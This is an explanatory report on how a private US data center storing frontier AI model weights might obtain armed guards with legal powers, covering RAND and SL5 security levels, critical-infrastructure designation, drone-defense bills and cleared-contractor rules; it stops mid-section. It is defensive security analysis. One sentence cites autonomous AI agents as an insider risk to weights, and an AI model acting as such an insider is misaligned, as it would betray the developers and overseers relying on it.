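# How a Private Facility Holding AI Model Weights Could Get an Armed Force with Legal Authority

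## Why would a site holding model weights need an armed force, and what may its guards do now?

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model. A developer produces them by running very large computations over training data, and anyone who copies them can run the model. In the United States, the weights of the most capable models are mostly stored in data centers owned by private companies, whose guards often work for a security contractor. These guards have little more legal power than any other citizen. An ordinary guard observes and calls the police, while an armed response force consists of guards on or near a site who have both the equipment and the authority to stop armed intruders.

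A private data center might get such a force through several legal routes. These include designating data centers as critical infrastructure, getting government approval for the company to hold classified information, using federal police or the National Guard, swearing in guards as deputy US marshals, moving to government land, and passing a new act of Congress. How much any of these would add depends on who might attack and how, and on what the guards on duty are already allowed to do.

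### Why a thief or saboteur might come in person

Copying a model costs far less than making one. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organization RAND, cited training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the weights avoids that expense, along with the data collection and research behind it. The thief still needs computing power to run the model, which is much less expensive than training, and the model's architecture, the structure the weights fit into. RAND considers the architecture harder to keep secret than the weights. The thief can then run the copy without the developer's monitoring or restrictions.

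RAND's researchers listed 38 ways to steal weights. Seven involve unauthorized physical access, ranging from leaving an infected USB stick in a parking lot to an armed break-in or a military takeover. Remote theft is usually safer for the attacker, who doesn't have to enter the building, but good defenses against it make physical theft more attractive. For example, RAND suggests capping how much data may leave a server holding the weights, for instance at 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate a one-terabyte model would take about 285 years to leak out, but a thief inside the building could carry it away on a pocket-sized drive. RAND warns that spending on defenses against one category of attack does not make up for a gap in another.

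Encryption gives attackers less reason to raid a site, but it doesn't remove the threat. RAND recommends encrypted storage even at its lowest security level, so a stolen drive may be useless without the key. But an intruder who reaches the machines can plant a device instead of taking a drive. Attackers posing as night janitors once planted keystroke recorders at Sumitomo Mitsui's bank in London in an attempt to steal hundreds of millions of pounds. The chips are another weak point. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) note in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* that the makers of commercial AI chips exclude physical attacks from the threats their protections address.

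A saboteur has an easier task than a thief because he doesn't need a key to do damage. RAND studied only theft, but Thiergart and colleagues also want to protect the integrity and availability of models. They reason that a state that cannot acquire a rival's most advanced AI may still want to deny it to the rival.

Strong guarding is useful even if nobody ever fires a shot, because it stops an adversary from relying on hired local criminals. Where a building is easy to enter, a capable adversary can hire them cheaply and anonymously, at almost no risk to itself. An armed break-in, as RAND describes it, takes trained agents who are ready to drug or overpower guards. It costs more than a quiet entry, can escalate quickly, and is easier to trace because people with that training tend to have visible links to whoever sent them. The likelihood of such a break-in is uncertain, and the security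 and AI experts whom RAND interviewed gave widely differing estimates for physical attacks.

### What the security standards ask of a building

RAND sorted defenses into five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attacker each should withstand. The levels mainly cover digital security, but each also includes physical security.

| Level | Attackers that the system should stop | Guards and buildings in RAND's benchmark |
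|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | An ordinary cloud provider's data center, with security guards |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted efforts | Guards admit only authorized people; staff log visitors |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, terrorist organizations, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Two locked entryways or staffed checkpoints on every path from public space to the machines; frequent sweeps for intruders, such as hourly |
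| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | People and digital systems guard every access route at all times; no one or two people can get in without further approval |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Multiple armed guards at all times; nobody works alone with the system; rigorous device inspections, such as weekly |

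RAND's benchmarks include armed guards only at the highest security level, SL5, and don't specify the guards' weapons or legal powers. RAND offers the benchmarks as information, and no compliance regime enforces them. In 2024 it judged that SL5 was not yet attainable and expected that reaching it would require help from the national security community. The experts RAND consulted disagreed most about the top two levels. Some thought SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation.

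The SL5 Task Force is trying to turn the highest level into a usable standard. It is a nonprofit that began work in March 2025 with engineers from AI labs, government specialists and data center operators. Thiergart and colleagues wrote the standard's first draft, version 0.1, which appeared in March 2026. They assume an adversary with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, years to work and a budget of up to $1 billion, and they include physical intrusion among its methods.

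The building requirements are based on ICD 705, the directive that governs the rooms where US intelligence agencies handle their most sensitive secrets. An intruder would have to pass through several layers, which may include a perimeter fence, access controls on the building and a controlled area inside it. The "Red Zone" is inside these layers and is a sealed enclosure that houses every system with network access to the protected material. Each Red Zone entrance has a vestibule with two interlocking doors and sensors to stop anyone slipping in behind an authorized person. At least two authorized people must be present at all times. Sensors cover every entry point and detect movement inside.

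The time allowed for responding to an alarm is 5 minutes for open storage, where material is accessible outside containers, and 15 minutes for closed storage, where staff lock it in government-approved containers before leaving the room. Racks of running servers look much more like open storage, so the 5-minute limit would presumably apply to a working data center.

Neither the facility chapter of the draft nor its section on physical controls requires an armed force. Thiergart and colleagues do not specify who must answer the alarm, what the responders should carry or what they may lawfully do when they arrive. Armed guards are also absent from the physical-security questions they leave open in Appendix A, which concern electromagnetic shielding, shared power and cooling, the separation of racks, rooms or buildings, and whether a company can credibly certify its own facility.

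The likely explanation for the omission is that version 0.1 covers only measures that take years to prepare, and a company can hire guards quickly. Getting legal authority for those guards could take longer, because it might require an agency's agreement or an act of Congress. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that companies may need classified contracts or new statutory authority to vet employees, but they do not raise the same issue for guards.

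The federal government's own draft is narrower. In July 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards and guidance, published SP 800-239, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), for public comment. The draft does not require an armed force, because it covers only the computing environment. Its four "zones" (access, management, computing and data storage) are functions of the computer system rather than fenced areas. It leaves the site perimeter and the building to a "correlative initiative", so a federal standard for physical protection may follow, but the draft does not indicate whether that standard would call for armed guards. For now, RAND's one sentence about multiple armed guards is the most direct support in these documents for an armed force.

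### Attacks, plots and threats so far

The most serious physical danger to data centers has come from a state at war. *Local Americans Beg Iran to Blow Up the Data Centers* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Iran has already struck non-AI data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. *Senior Iranian official threatens to attack cables, data centers, and AI facilities* (Fortune, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the official threatened such targets in the region if the war escalated sharply again. The official, Mohsen Rezaei, head of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, returned to the subject in a CNN interview that aired on November 30. *Iran threatens US-owned data centers* (Cook, 2026) reports that this second threat was conditional on new American strikes against Iran and covered US-linked sites in the Middle East, where many American firms have AI data centers, but not buildings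 on US soil.

The known cases inside the United States are smaller and more ordinary. RAND's example of an armed break-in happened in 2007 at a Chicago data center, where attackers incapacitated the guard and took server equipment worth thousands of dollars. It was the facility's fourth break-in in two years. In 2021 the FBI arrested Seth Aaron Pendley, a Texan who had tried to buy plastic explosive from an undercover FBI employee for an attack on an Amazon data center in Ashburn, Virginia. He pleaded guilty and was sentenced to ten years in prison.

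Public hostility to data centers has grown since then. After the November interview, Landymore found Americans on social media jokingly inviting Iran to strike local data centers, and some of them posted locations. Voters had also just approved all but one of 41 local ballot measures on restricting AI data centers. Neither the jokes nor the votes show that anyone is planning an attack. The posted locations do make an attacker's reconnaissance easier, though a large data center is hard to hide anyway.

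None of these American cases involved model weights, since the Chicago thieves took hardware and Pendley wanted to destroy a building. The argument for an armed response force therefore rests more on the growing value of weights than on anything that has happened to them.

Guards can stop people who come to the site, such as burglars, a small raiding party or someone trying to bring a bomb through the gate, but not a missile or a remote hacker. Drones raise the separate question of who may lawfully bring them down.

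Most insiders will also get past the guards. Guards can enforce a ban on phones and storage devices and refuse entry to anyone who arrives without a second authorized person. But an employee who has permission to enter and plans to take data out gives them little to notice. Guo and Tomlinson call insiders a critical risk and include autonomous AI agents, which guards can do nothing to stop.

Guards could not stop an army either. In one of RAND's examples, soldiers broke into data centers across Myanmar during the 2021 coup and held employees who resisted at gunpoint. An armed response force at a private site is useful against threats between a lone burglar and a military assault, where the attackers are ready to use violence but their sponsor wants to avoid open war.

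### What a private guard may do today

State law mostly determines what a private guard may do. States generally license guards or the companies that employ them, and they usually require a further permit and training before a guard may carry a gun on duty. The permit does not give the guard police powers. To detain an intruder, a guard normally relies on citizen's arrest, the rule that lets a private person seize someone who commits certain crimes in front of them or who has committed a felony. This is riskier than a police arrest. In California, a private person who arrests someone for a felony that took place out of sight must be right that a felony occurred, while a police officer needs only probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe it. A guard who gets this wrong may face a lawsuit for false imprisonment, and so may the employer. In general, a guard may use deadly force,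 meaning force likely to cause death or serious injury, only against an imminent threat of death or serious injury to someone, or in some states to stop certain violent felonies. A guard generally may not shoot merely to save property, but the Texas penal code permits deadly force, under strict conditions, against a thief who is fleeing at night with property that the owner could not otherwise recover. Guards can carry handguns and, where state rules and their permits allow, shotguns or semi-automatic rifles. Federal law has banned private possession of newer machine guns since 1986, and it tightly restricts grenades and other explosive weapons. Some guards have wider powers, however. A few states, among them Virginia and North Carolina, commission some privately employed officers with arrest power, and federal statutes give wider powers to guards at certain nuclear sites.

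### The example site and its guards

Suppose a company owns a data center campus in one US state. The campus holds frontier weights, meaning the weights of a model at or near the limit of current capability, and no federal agency is a tenant. State-licensed contract guards carrying handguns patrol it. One night, armed intruders breach the fence, force their way into the data hall, pull storage drives from the racks and flee.

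The guards' legal position changes several times in those few minutes. At the fence they face trespassers, whom they may challenge and perhaps detain, although the company may have told them only to watch and call the police. If an intruder points a weapon at somebody, the guards may shoot to defend that person, as any bystander could. Once the intruders are running for their vehicle, the danger to life may have passed, and in most states a guard who then fires at them to save the drives risks prosecution. The law ordinarily treats the drives as property, however much harm the model on them could do in the wrong hands. Even police officers may not shoot a fleeing thief just to get property back. They need probable cause to believe that the person poses a serious danger to others.

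If the vehicle reaches the public road, the guards have no general power to pull it over. They can follow it and keep the police informed, but they must obey traffic laws. If the weights on the drives are readable, an hour's delay may give the thieves time to copy them, and recovering the drives would then no longer undo the theft.

Real authority for the guards at this site would have five parts, and a legal route can supply one of them while leaving the others as they are:

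- Weapons: what the guards may lawfully possess and carry, and whether that is enough against the attackers they are likely to meet.
- Arrest power: legal authority to take a person into custody beyond what any citizen may do.
- Deadly force: the circumstances in which the guards may shoot, including whether they may do so to stop intruders from escaping with weights.
- Territory: where their powers apply, whether only inside the fence or also on the access road, on neighboring land and during a pursuit.
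- Legal protection: what shields a guard from criminal charges and damages after a reasonable decision, and who pays after a bad one.

Each route has to pass three tests. Feasibility is whether the company could obtain the force for a privately owned building without a federal tenant, and if so, under which law, with whose consent, and how soon. Cost includes the money, who pays it, and the conditions attached, such as government vetting of employees or limits on who may enter the campus. Accountability concerns who commands and disciplines the guards, who investigates when one of them fires, and whom the injured person can sue, especially if a guard mistook an employee for an intruder.

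## Does naming data centers critical infrastructure give their guards new powers?

Designation as critical infrastructure would not by itself let a guard at the example site carry a different weapon, arrest anyone or fire at a fleeing thief. It brings a facility or an industry into a federal system of planning, advice and information sharing, and in some industries separate laws add security duties. Under a bill introduced in 2026, designation would also bring a power to use force, but only against drones.

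### What designation does

Shortly after the September 11 attacks in 2001, Congress defined critical infrastructure as systems and assets so vital to the country that their "incapacity or destruction" would badly damage national security, the economy, or public health or safety. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026), that definition is still law, and many later statutes and directives use it.

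The definition doesn't fit the theft of model weights well, because a thief who copies them neither disables nor destroys anything. A data center therefore qualifies more easily if banks, hospitals and government agencies depend on it than if it only holds something worth stealing. A campus that a company uses only to train its own models would have a weaker claim on that ground, though the government could still argue that losing it would harm national security.

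The federal government designates critical infrastructure at two levels, the sector and the individual facility. The *National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience* (NSM-22), which President Joe Biden issued on April 30, 2024, lists the current 16 sectors and gives each a lead agency, or occasionally two. For example, the Treasury leads for financial services and the Department of Energy for energy. Data centers have no sector of their own and fall mainly under information technology and communications, both of which the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) leads. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which is part of DHS, coordinates the work across the sectors.

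A lead agency is the sector's everyday contact in the federal government. It assesses risks, passes on intelligence, offers technical help and recommends protective measures. The FBI and the rest of the Justice Department lead the response if terrorists threaten a facility. Biden left owners primarily responsible for securing their own assets, and none of the duties he assigned to agencies and owners gives private guards weapons or the power to arrest.

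The memorandum pushes agencies to set minimum security requirements and tells them to draft a request to Congress where their existing powers are too weak for that. The same limit applies to guards, because a president can direct how agencies use the powers they have but can't give private employees a federal power of arrest without legislation.

Federal lists can also include individual facilities. DHS began compiling a national database of important assets after 2001, and by 2006 it had grown from 160 entries to 77,069, including petting zoos and water parks. Congress then required a shorter, classified list of assets whose loss would be catastrophic for a region or the country. According to the Congressional Research Service, that list had 1,404 entries in May 2021, and DHS put 88 of them in the top level. DHS has chosen assets by weighing deaths, economic loss, the length of a mass evacuation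 and the effect on national security. A site holding frontier weights might qualify on the last of these. NSM-22 added a non-public list of "systemically important entities", which are organizations rather than buildings. Being listed affects how much federal attention an owner gets, and regulators may consider it when they set requirements, but it doesn't change the guards' powers.

The label can matter indirectly through state law. Several states, including Louisiana and Oklahoma, punish trespass on listed critical infrastructure more severely than ordinary trespass, and sometimes as a felony. The right to make a citizen's arrest often depends on whether the crime is a felony, so guards in a state whose list includes data centers may be able to detain an intruder they could otherwise only ask to leave. They would face the same legal risk as before in making the arrest.

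The federal help that comes with designation has also shrunk. CISA has offered owners free security assessments and advisers who visit sites, but press reports in 2025 suggested that up to a third of its staff might leave. In March 2025 DHS ended the legal framework that let companies and agencies discuss weaknesses in confidence. Geller (2026) reported in *DHS proposes new critical infrastructure security framework* that DHS had proposed a replacement by July 2026, after complaints from experts and infrastructure operators.

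### Whether anything has changed since 2024

NSM-22 appears to still be in force, but it is under review. In March 2025 President Trump ordered the national security adviser to review it within 180 days and recommend what to revise, rescind or replace. A year later the Congressional Research Service still described 16 critical infrastructure sectors and noted that the new policy documents were not available.

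The White House has since published two relevant documents. *National Resilience Strategy* (2026), from June, calls for simpler governance across the infrastructure sectors and fewer advisory bodies, but it doesn't mention the memorandum or data centers. It also calls for states, communities and companies to rely less on federal intervention. It reserves the federal role for events that no state or company can handle, so it offers little encouragement to a company that wants federal guards. In late November, *President Trump Unleashes Whole-of-Government Effort to Protect America's Critical Infrastructure* (2026) announced a coordinated effort to modernize federal systems. Neither document is known to have replaced NSM-22 or created a sector for data centers.

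DiMolfetta (2026), in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*, reported in June that the president had issued another directive, ordering agencies to guard frontier models and their data centers from foreign adversaries. This could lead the agencies to offer companies more help, but a company's own guards would still need a statute to have police powers.

The government also keeps a list of critical technologies, which is easy to confuse with the list of critical infrastructure sectors. The White House dropped data centers from the technology list in August 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *White House cuts data centers, batteries, and AR*. The change did not affect their status as critical infrastructure, because the technology list covers fields of research and development, not the protection of buildings.

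### Security duties without police powers

Some industries designated as critical infrastructure must also follow security rules. These rules can require a company to protect a site well, but they have generally left its guards with the powers of private citizens.

The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, which CISA ran until 2023, were a demanding example. Companies that held more than set amounts of certain dangerous chemicals had to report them to DHS, which sorted the riskiest sites into four tiers. Each of these sites had to assess its weaknesses and write a security plan that met federal standards, including those for perimeter security, staff vetting and attack response. Federal inspectors checked that sites followed their plans, and DHS could fine companies that did not comply. However, the statute barred DHS from rejecting a plan because it lacked a particular measure, so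 DHS could not require armed guards. Guards that a company chose to hire gained no power of arrest from the program.

The program's end shows the risk of relying on temporary legislation. The House voted 409 to 1 to extend it for two years, but the bill stalled in the Senate and the program lapsed in July 2023. CISA continued to offer chemical companies voluntary advice, but in its 2026 budget request it proposed phasing out the chemical inspectors.

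Ports have a similar regime that is still in force. Biden noted in NSM-22 that the Coast Guard and the Transportation Security Administration have broad authority to write and enforce security rules for maritime transportation. Under the Maritime Transportation Security Act of 2002, the owner of a regulated port facility must appoint a security officer, assess the site's weaknesses and get the Coast Guard's approval for a security plan. The plan must cover access control, surveillance and the extra steps the facility will take when the Coast Guard raises the threat level. Coast Guard personnel may carry firearms and make arrests. The law also lets state and local police arrest people for felony violations of Coast Guard security zones, but Congress did not extend that power to the terminal's private guards.

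A law of this kind for data centers could therefore require a company to hire more guards, or to have them answer an alarm within the five minutes that the SL5 draft allows for open storage, without giving them any arrest power beyond citizen's arrest. Guards at some nuclear sites have wider powers, but those come from separate statutes, not from the nuclear sector's place on the list of critical infrastructure.

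### The April 2026 hearing and H.R. 8711

On April 29, 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee's cybersecurity subcommittee held a hearing on whether data centers should be their own critical infrastructure sector. Andy Ogles, a Tennessee Republican, complained in his opening remarks that the current system does not make clear which agency should understand the risk, work with the industry or lead the response to an attack. CyberScoop's *Congress, industry ponder government posture for protecting data centers* reported that most witnesses favored some change. Robert Mayer of USTelecom, an industry group, saw a benefit in a coordinating council for data centers. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, suggested one sector for data centers and cloud providers together, because the same companies own much of both. Samuel Visner, who chairs a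 space industry group for sharing threat information, agreed that data centers need to be recognized and protected as critical infrastructure.

The fourth witness, Scott Algeier, who runs the equivalent body for information technology companies, took no position on a separate sector and told the subcommittee that data centers were already part of the discussions. The disagreement was about who should coordinate with whom, and nobody in CyberScoop's account asked for arrest power or an armed force. The United Kingdom has already given data centers their own sector.

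Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs expressed a similar reservation, telling ClearanceJobs that a sector label matters only if it brings practical coordination and federal partners whom operators trust in a crisis. Companies like his sell security services and may gain from tougher requirements, but the cuts at CISA support his point.

A week after the hearing, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the *Data Infrastructure Risk Reduction Act* (2026) as H.R. 8711. It would give DHS 180 days to identify the data centers that should count as critical infrastructure and to send Congress a strategy for defending them from outside attackers. DHS would also have to consider the power lines, substations and water supplies that serve these sites, and the risks to people who live nearby. The bill does not mention model weights and gives guards no powers. The strategy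 might be its most useful product for the example site, because DHS could use it to recommend such powers to Congress.

### What the law allows against drones now

A guard who shoots down a drone over the example site today may be committing a federal crime. Federal law treats a drone as an aircraft, and destroying an aircraft can bring up to 20 years in prison. Taking over a drone's controls may violate computer fraud and aircraft piracy laws, and intercepting the signals between the drone and its pilot may violate wiretap law. Private use of radio jammers is also illegal. A guard can usually watch the drone with a camera and call the police.

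In 2018, Congress made an exception for DHS and the Justice Department in a section of the Homeland Security Act codified at 6 U.S.C. 124n. When a drone poses a credible threat to a facility the section covers, authorized personnel may track the drone, intercept its signals, warn its operator, take control of it, seize it, or use reasonable force to disable or destroy it.

Congress passed the SAFER SKIES Act in December 2025 as part of the defense authorization act for 2026. The act extended the exception to state, local, tribal and territorial police who have completed the required training, and an interim rule implementing it followed in 2026. A company can therefore ask its local police for help, but that is of little use if the nearest trained officers are an hour away. Federal agencies are still working out how to cooperate with each other. Vincent (2026), in *Agencies agree to counter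 unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety*, reported a new agreement between them in November, after a surge of unauthorized flights over sensitive American sites.

### A bill that would let private guards stop drones

On April 22, 2026, Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the *Critical Infrastructure Airspace Defense Act* as S. 4380. It would extend the drone exception to the owners and operators of designated facilities and to their security staff and contractors, so contract guards like those at the example site could use it. According to CBS News' *Sen. Tom Cotton pushes bill to allow drones to be stopped*, one of the incidents behind the concern about drones happened in 2020, when a drone apparently modified to cause a short circuit crashed near an electrical substation in Pennsylvania.

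The secretary of homeland security would decide which facilities are "high-risk", after consulting the secretary of energy. The bill requires the secretary to designate nuclear power plants, key substations, transformer stations and the control centers of the main power grid. That list does not include data centers, but it is only a minimum. Cotton told the Daily Caller News Foundation that AI data centers "could potentially qualify" if DHS designated them (*New Republican Legislation Could Be Arming BlackRock-Owned Data Centers*). He thought their heavy use of electricity and their importance to the economy or national security could justify designation. A company could ask DHS to designate its data center, but nothing in the bill entitles it to a designation.

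Even with designation, each guard would first need federal training and certification, under a program that DHS would have 180 days to set up. The program would test legal, operational and technical skills and require coordination with the Federal Aviation Administration, so that guards do not endanger other aircraft. Guards could use only equipment on the approved list that existing law already provides for. Representative Matt Van Epps, the House sponsor, said the technologies at issue include jamming, spoofing (feeding a drone false signals), directed-energy systems, projectiles and nets, and that DHS would decide which ones companies may use. Jamming may need a further change in the law, because the Senate bill exempts these guards from the laws on aircraft, computer fraud and wiretapping but does not name the Communications Act, which bans private jammers.

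The authority would expire on September 30, 2031. If Congress passed the bill in early 2027 and DHS met its deadline, guards might begin to qualify around mid-2027 and would have about four years to use the power.

The bill would also authorize $250 million in grants for fiscal years 2027 through 2031, an average of $50 million a year shared among all designated facilities. Congress would still have to appropriate the money. Larry Fink, head of the investment firm BlackRock, has put the cost of a one-gigawatt data center at $50 billion to $75 billion, so the grants would hardly matter to a frontier AI company. Such a company can afford anti-drone equipment but mainly lacks permission to use it.

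The protection from lawsuits is more generous. The bill would treat a guard's authorized act as a federal action for liability purposes and would bar civil and criminal claims against the guard and the company, except for gross negligence or willful misconduct. If a certified guard disabled a threatening drone and it fell on a car outside the fence, the driver could not recover from the guard or the company by proving ordinary carelessness. The Senate bill does not provide for the government to pay instead, so the driver might have no one to sue. The protection covers only acts within the new authority, so it would depend largely on whether the drone posed a "credible threat", a term the bill does not define.

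### The dispute over private power

Christabel Randolph of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group, told the Daily Caller News Foundation that the bill amounts to "the privatization of a sovereign enforcement power". In her view, it would give companies with profit motives and little public accountability the authority to disable or destroy aircraft, while taxpayers helped pay for the security of some of the country's richest firms. She also worried about systems that identify and stop a drone without a human decision. CBS News reported that civil liberties groups and some aviation interests have raised privacy concerns about badly regulated drone defenses.

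Cotton answered that the bill has several layers of safeguards and allows action only against a credible threat. Van Epps argued that one drone attack on a chemical plant, a substation or a water treatment plant could disrupt vital services and endanger many people.

The safeguards limit who may act and with what equipment, so the bill is much narrower than a general license to shoot at drones. They are a less convincing answer to Randolph's point about accountability. The company's own employee would have only a few minutes before a drone reached the building to judge whether the threat was credible, and the liability clause would shield both the employee and the company from liability for a careless mistake. DHS would have to report to Congress on how companies used the power, but a report would not compensate anyone. Randolph also expects that companies could later use the bill as a legal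 foundation for wider powers. These would include an armed force with authority over intruders on the ground, so a supporter of that idea may see this possibility as an advantage.

Neither version of the bill is known to have left committee. The Senate sent Cotton's to its Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs. Van Epps introduced the *Critical Infrastructure Airspace Defense Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on June 9 as H.R. 9232, and the House referred it to three committees. The most obvious way to pass it is as part of the annual defense authorization act, as Congress did with the SAFER SKIES Act. D'Urso (2026), in *FY27 NDAA Advances with New A-10 Oversight*, reported that the House Armed Services Committee had backed counter-drone measures in its draft of the 2027 act. But it did so before Van Epps introduced his bill, and it is not clear that the proposal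 to empower private owners has been added to the defense act since.

If the bill became law and DHS designated the example site, a certified guard could bring down a drone the raiders had sent ahead to find the patrols, provided its flight counted as a credible threat. The guard would still have only a private citizen's powers against raiders who came through the fence on foot.

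## Does becoming a cleared defense contractor bring armed protection?

A cleared contractor is a company that the federal government has approved to hold classified information. Clearance would put the example site under detailed federal rules on vetting, storage and alarms, and a federal agency would inspect it. But its guards would keep the same weapons and powers, because the clearance program leaves both to state law. Guards at private defense plants had military status and a right to arrest people during the Second World War, but that was on the Army's orders.

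### How a company gets cleared

The rules of the industrial security program are in part 117 of title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The Department of Defense turned an older manual into binding regulation with its *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020). The regulation covers classified information that the government discloses to contractors or that contractors develop themselves.

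A federal agency or an already cleared contractor must sponsor a company for clearance and show that it needs classified information for government work. The government then examines who owns the company, whether foreign investors could influence it, and whether its senior managers qualify for clearance. Employees who need access go through individual background checks, and only US citizens are eligible for a full clearance. An AI developer with foreign investors and many foreign researchers may find this process harder than a traditional arms maker does.

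Even a cleared company needs government approval of its storage before it may keep classified material on its premises. eCFR's *Safeguarding classified information* currently allows approved containers, vaults and "open storage areas", which are rooms built to a federal standard. A data hall would have to be an open storage area. eCFR's *Open storage areas* requires the walls, floor and ceiling to be permanent and attached to each other, and any break-in to leave visible traces.

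The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), part of the Pentagon, oversees cleared companies for the Defense Department and many civilian agencies. It inspects their sites, and a company that fails to fix serious problems can lose its clearance and therefore its classified work. DCSA has no comparable power over a guard who shoots the wrong person. That guard would answer to the employer, the state licensing authority and the courts, as at any other private site.

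### What the rules ask of guards

The alarm must be on whenever no cleared person is in the storage area. If it goes off, a monitoring station staffed by people with Secret clearance sends a team to investigate. eCFR's *Storage* gives the team 5 minutes to reach an open storage area with Top Secret material, or 15 minutes if other layers of security surround it. The limit for Secret material is 30 minutes, and a company may instead have a cleared employee inspect the area every four hours.

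The SL5 draft's 5-minute limit for open storage is stricter than the limit at many cleared sites. The example site has a fence and patrols, so the government might well allow it 15 minutes. The overseeing agency can extend the limit for Top Secret material to 30 minutes where traffic or distance makes a faster response impractical, and responders only have to meet the limit 80 percent of the time. Raiders who need only a few minutes in the data hall could be gone before a team that met these rules arrived.

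Alarm responders may be the company's own guards, guards from the monitoring station, a subcontracted guard service or local police. They must find out whether anyone has broken in and, "if possible, assist in the apprehension" of the intruders. The alarm rules don't mention weapons or arrest power, so a private guard who wants to hold an intruder must rely on citizen's arrest. Guards without clearance may make the first check, but if the alarm doesn't reset and they see damage, they must stay until a cleared team relieves them. If no guards or police are available, the agency may let ordinary cleared employees answer the alarm alone. These rules are sensible for discovering a burglary and limiting who sees the secrets, but they would do little against an armed raid.

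Two other requirements could help the example site more. A company that relies mainly on local police to answer alarms must get the department's written assurance that officers can arrive in time. That assurance may help more than another contract guard would, because police have wider powers. The company must also post notices that people entering or leaving are subject to inspection, and it may search them at random, which could help guards catch an insider with a drive in his bag. It must take legal advice when it writes the search procedures.

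### Whether model weights could come under the program

Most weights at private companies are not classified, and the government would struggle to classify them. Executive Order 13526, the basis of the classification system, covers only information that the government owns, controls or produces, or that others produce for it. Weights that a company trains with its own money for its own customers normally fall outside that definition. Nuclear weapons design is an exception, because the Atomic Energy Act makes it secret even if a private person works it out independently. Congress has passed no similar law for AI.

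In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, Arnold (2025) argues for a new classification system that would treat the riskiest models, and the methods for building them, as state secrets. Staff at the companies developing them would need federal clearance. Arnold, a political scientist who has written about the harms of government secrecy, thinks public disclosure alone can't protect AI companies from foreign spies. His proposal would bring weights under the program directly, but the commercial cost could be enormous. Every machine holding a classified model would need government approval, and a company could hardly serve millions of customers that way.

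A classified contract can put a copy of a model on a classified network without making the original classified. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, reports that eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, agreed in May 2026 to deploy their AI on the Pentagon's classified networks. The Pentagon was in a dispute with Anthropic over military uses of its models and left the company out. A copy on those networks gets whatever protection the networks have, but a nearly identical copy may remain in the company's ordinary data center, and a thief would have reason to target that one instead.

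The example site would enter the program only if an agency placed classified work there. The company could then keep backup copies of its other weights in the same secure area. It couldn't keep the copies that serve the public there, because those need a connection to outside networks.

Thiergart and colleagues suggest that vetting may be the greater attraction of a classified contract. For a company without one, their draft replaces government clearances with the company's own and lets the company's security chief approve the building. If the company did classified work, outsiders would check both the staff and the building.

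### Security as a condition of selling to the government

The government can also attach security requirements to a purchase without classifying anything. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND report, studied seven American security regimes, including those for nuclear and chemical sites, and outlined four approaches for AI developers:

- Congress could create a regulator that sets binding standards for all developers of high-risk models.
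- The government could authorize developers for federal use if they meet its security requirements.
- The industry could run its own certification program.
- Companies could regulate themselves with more government help, including access to federal personnel vetting.

The authorization program would extend FedRAMP, the government's process for approving cloud services. Developers that handled more sensitive government data would face stricter requirements. Outside assessors would audit developers, and those that fell short could lose their authorization. The program would need no new law, but a developer could avoid it by not selling to the government, and Mitch and colleagues warn that very strict requirements might drive developers away. They rate the program's security as medium, and the binding standards are the only approach they say would defend against nation-states. All four approaches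 aim to get companies to adopt better security, not to give guards more power. Some AI developers might pay for more guards to keep federal customers, but these would be ordinary private guards.

Congress has already adopted a version of the purchasing approach for the military. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), part of the annual defense authorization act, became law on December 18, 2025, and requires the Pentagon to write a framework for the cyber and physical security of AI systems it acquires. The section expressly covers model weights and applies to contractors that develop, deploy, store or host the systems, so it could reach a private data center that holds no classified information. The strictest tier must offer protection similar to that of national security systems, the government's most sensitive computer networks.

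This purchasing provision is the most promising one for physical protection, but its effect depends on the requirements the Pentagon writes. The strictest tier is aimed at highly capable "cyber threat actors", and the section doesn't mention guards or weapons. The Pentagon must also weigh any requirement against how much it could slow AI development. Contractors have no new duties until the Pentagon changes its procurement rules or takes similar action. Section 1512 of the same act separately orders a security policy for AI used inside the department, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*.

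In October 2026, Senators Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, proposed a bill that would set reporting duties for companies with Pentagon AI deals worth at least $100 million. According to Vincent, the companies would have to tell the Pentagon what security measures they use and who has access to model weights, and confirm at least every 90 days that the information was still accurate. They would also have to report a theft of weights within 72 hours of discovering it, which would help investigators more than guards.

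The 2027 defense authorization act could carry further provisions. As of mid-October, the full House had passed its version, but only a committee had approved the Senate's (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). An earlier House subcommittee draft, the House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA CITI Print*, included a program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities.

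### The Auxiliary Military Police

During the Second World War, the War Department used its contracts to greatly increase the number of guards at private plants. On December 12, 1941, five days after Pearl Harbor, President Franklin Roosevelt authorized the secretary of war to protect strategic sites with military guards and "other appropriate measures". In July 1942 the Army began to give private plant guards a public role by enrolling them as civilian auxiliaries to its military police.

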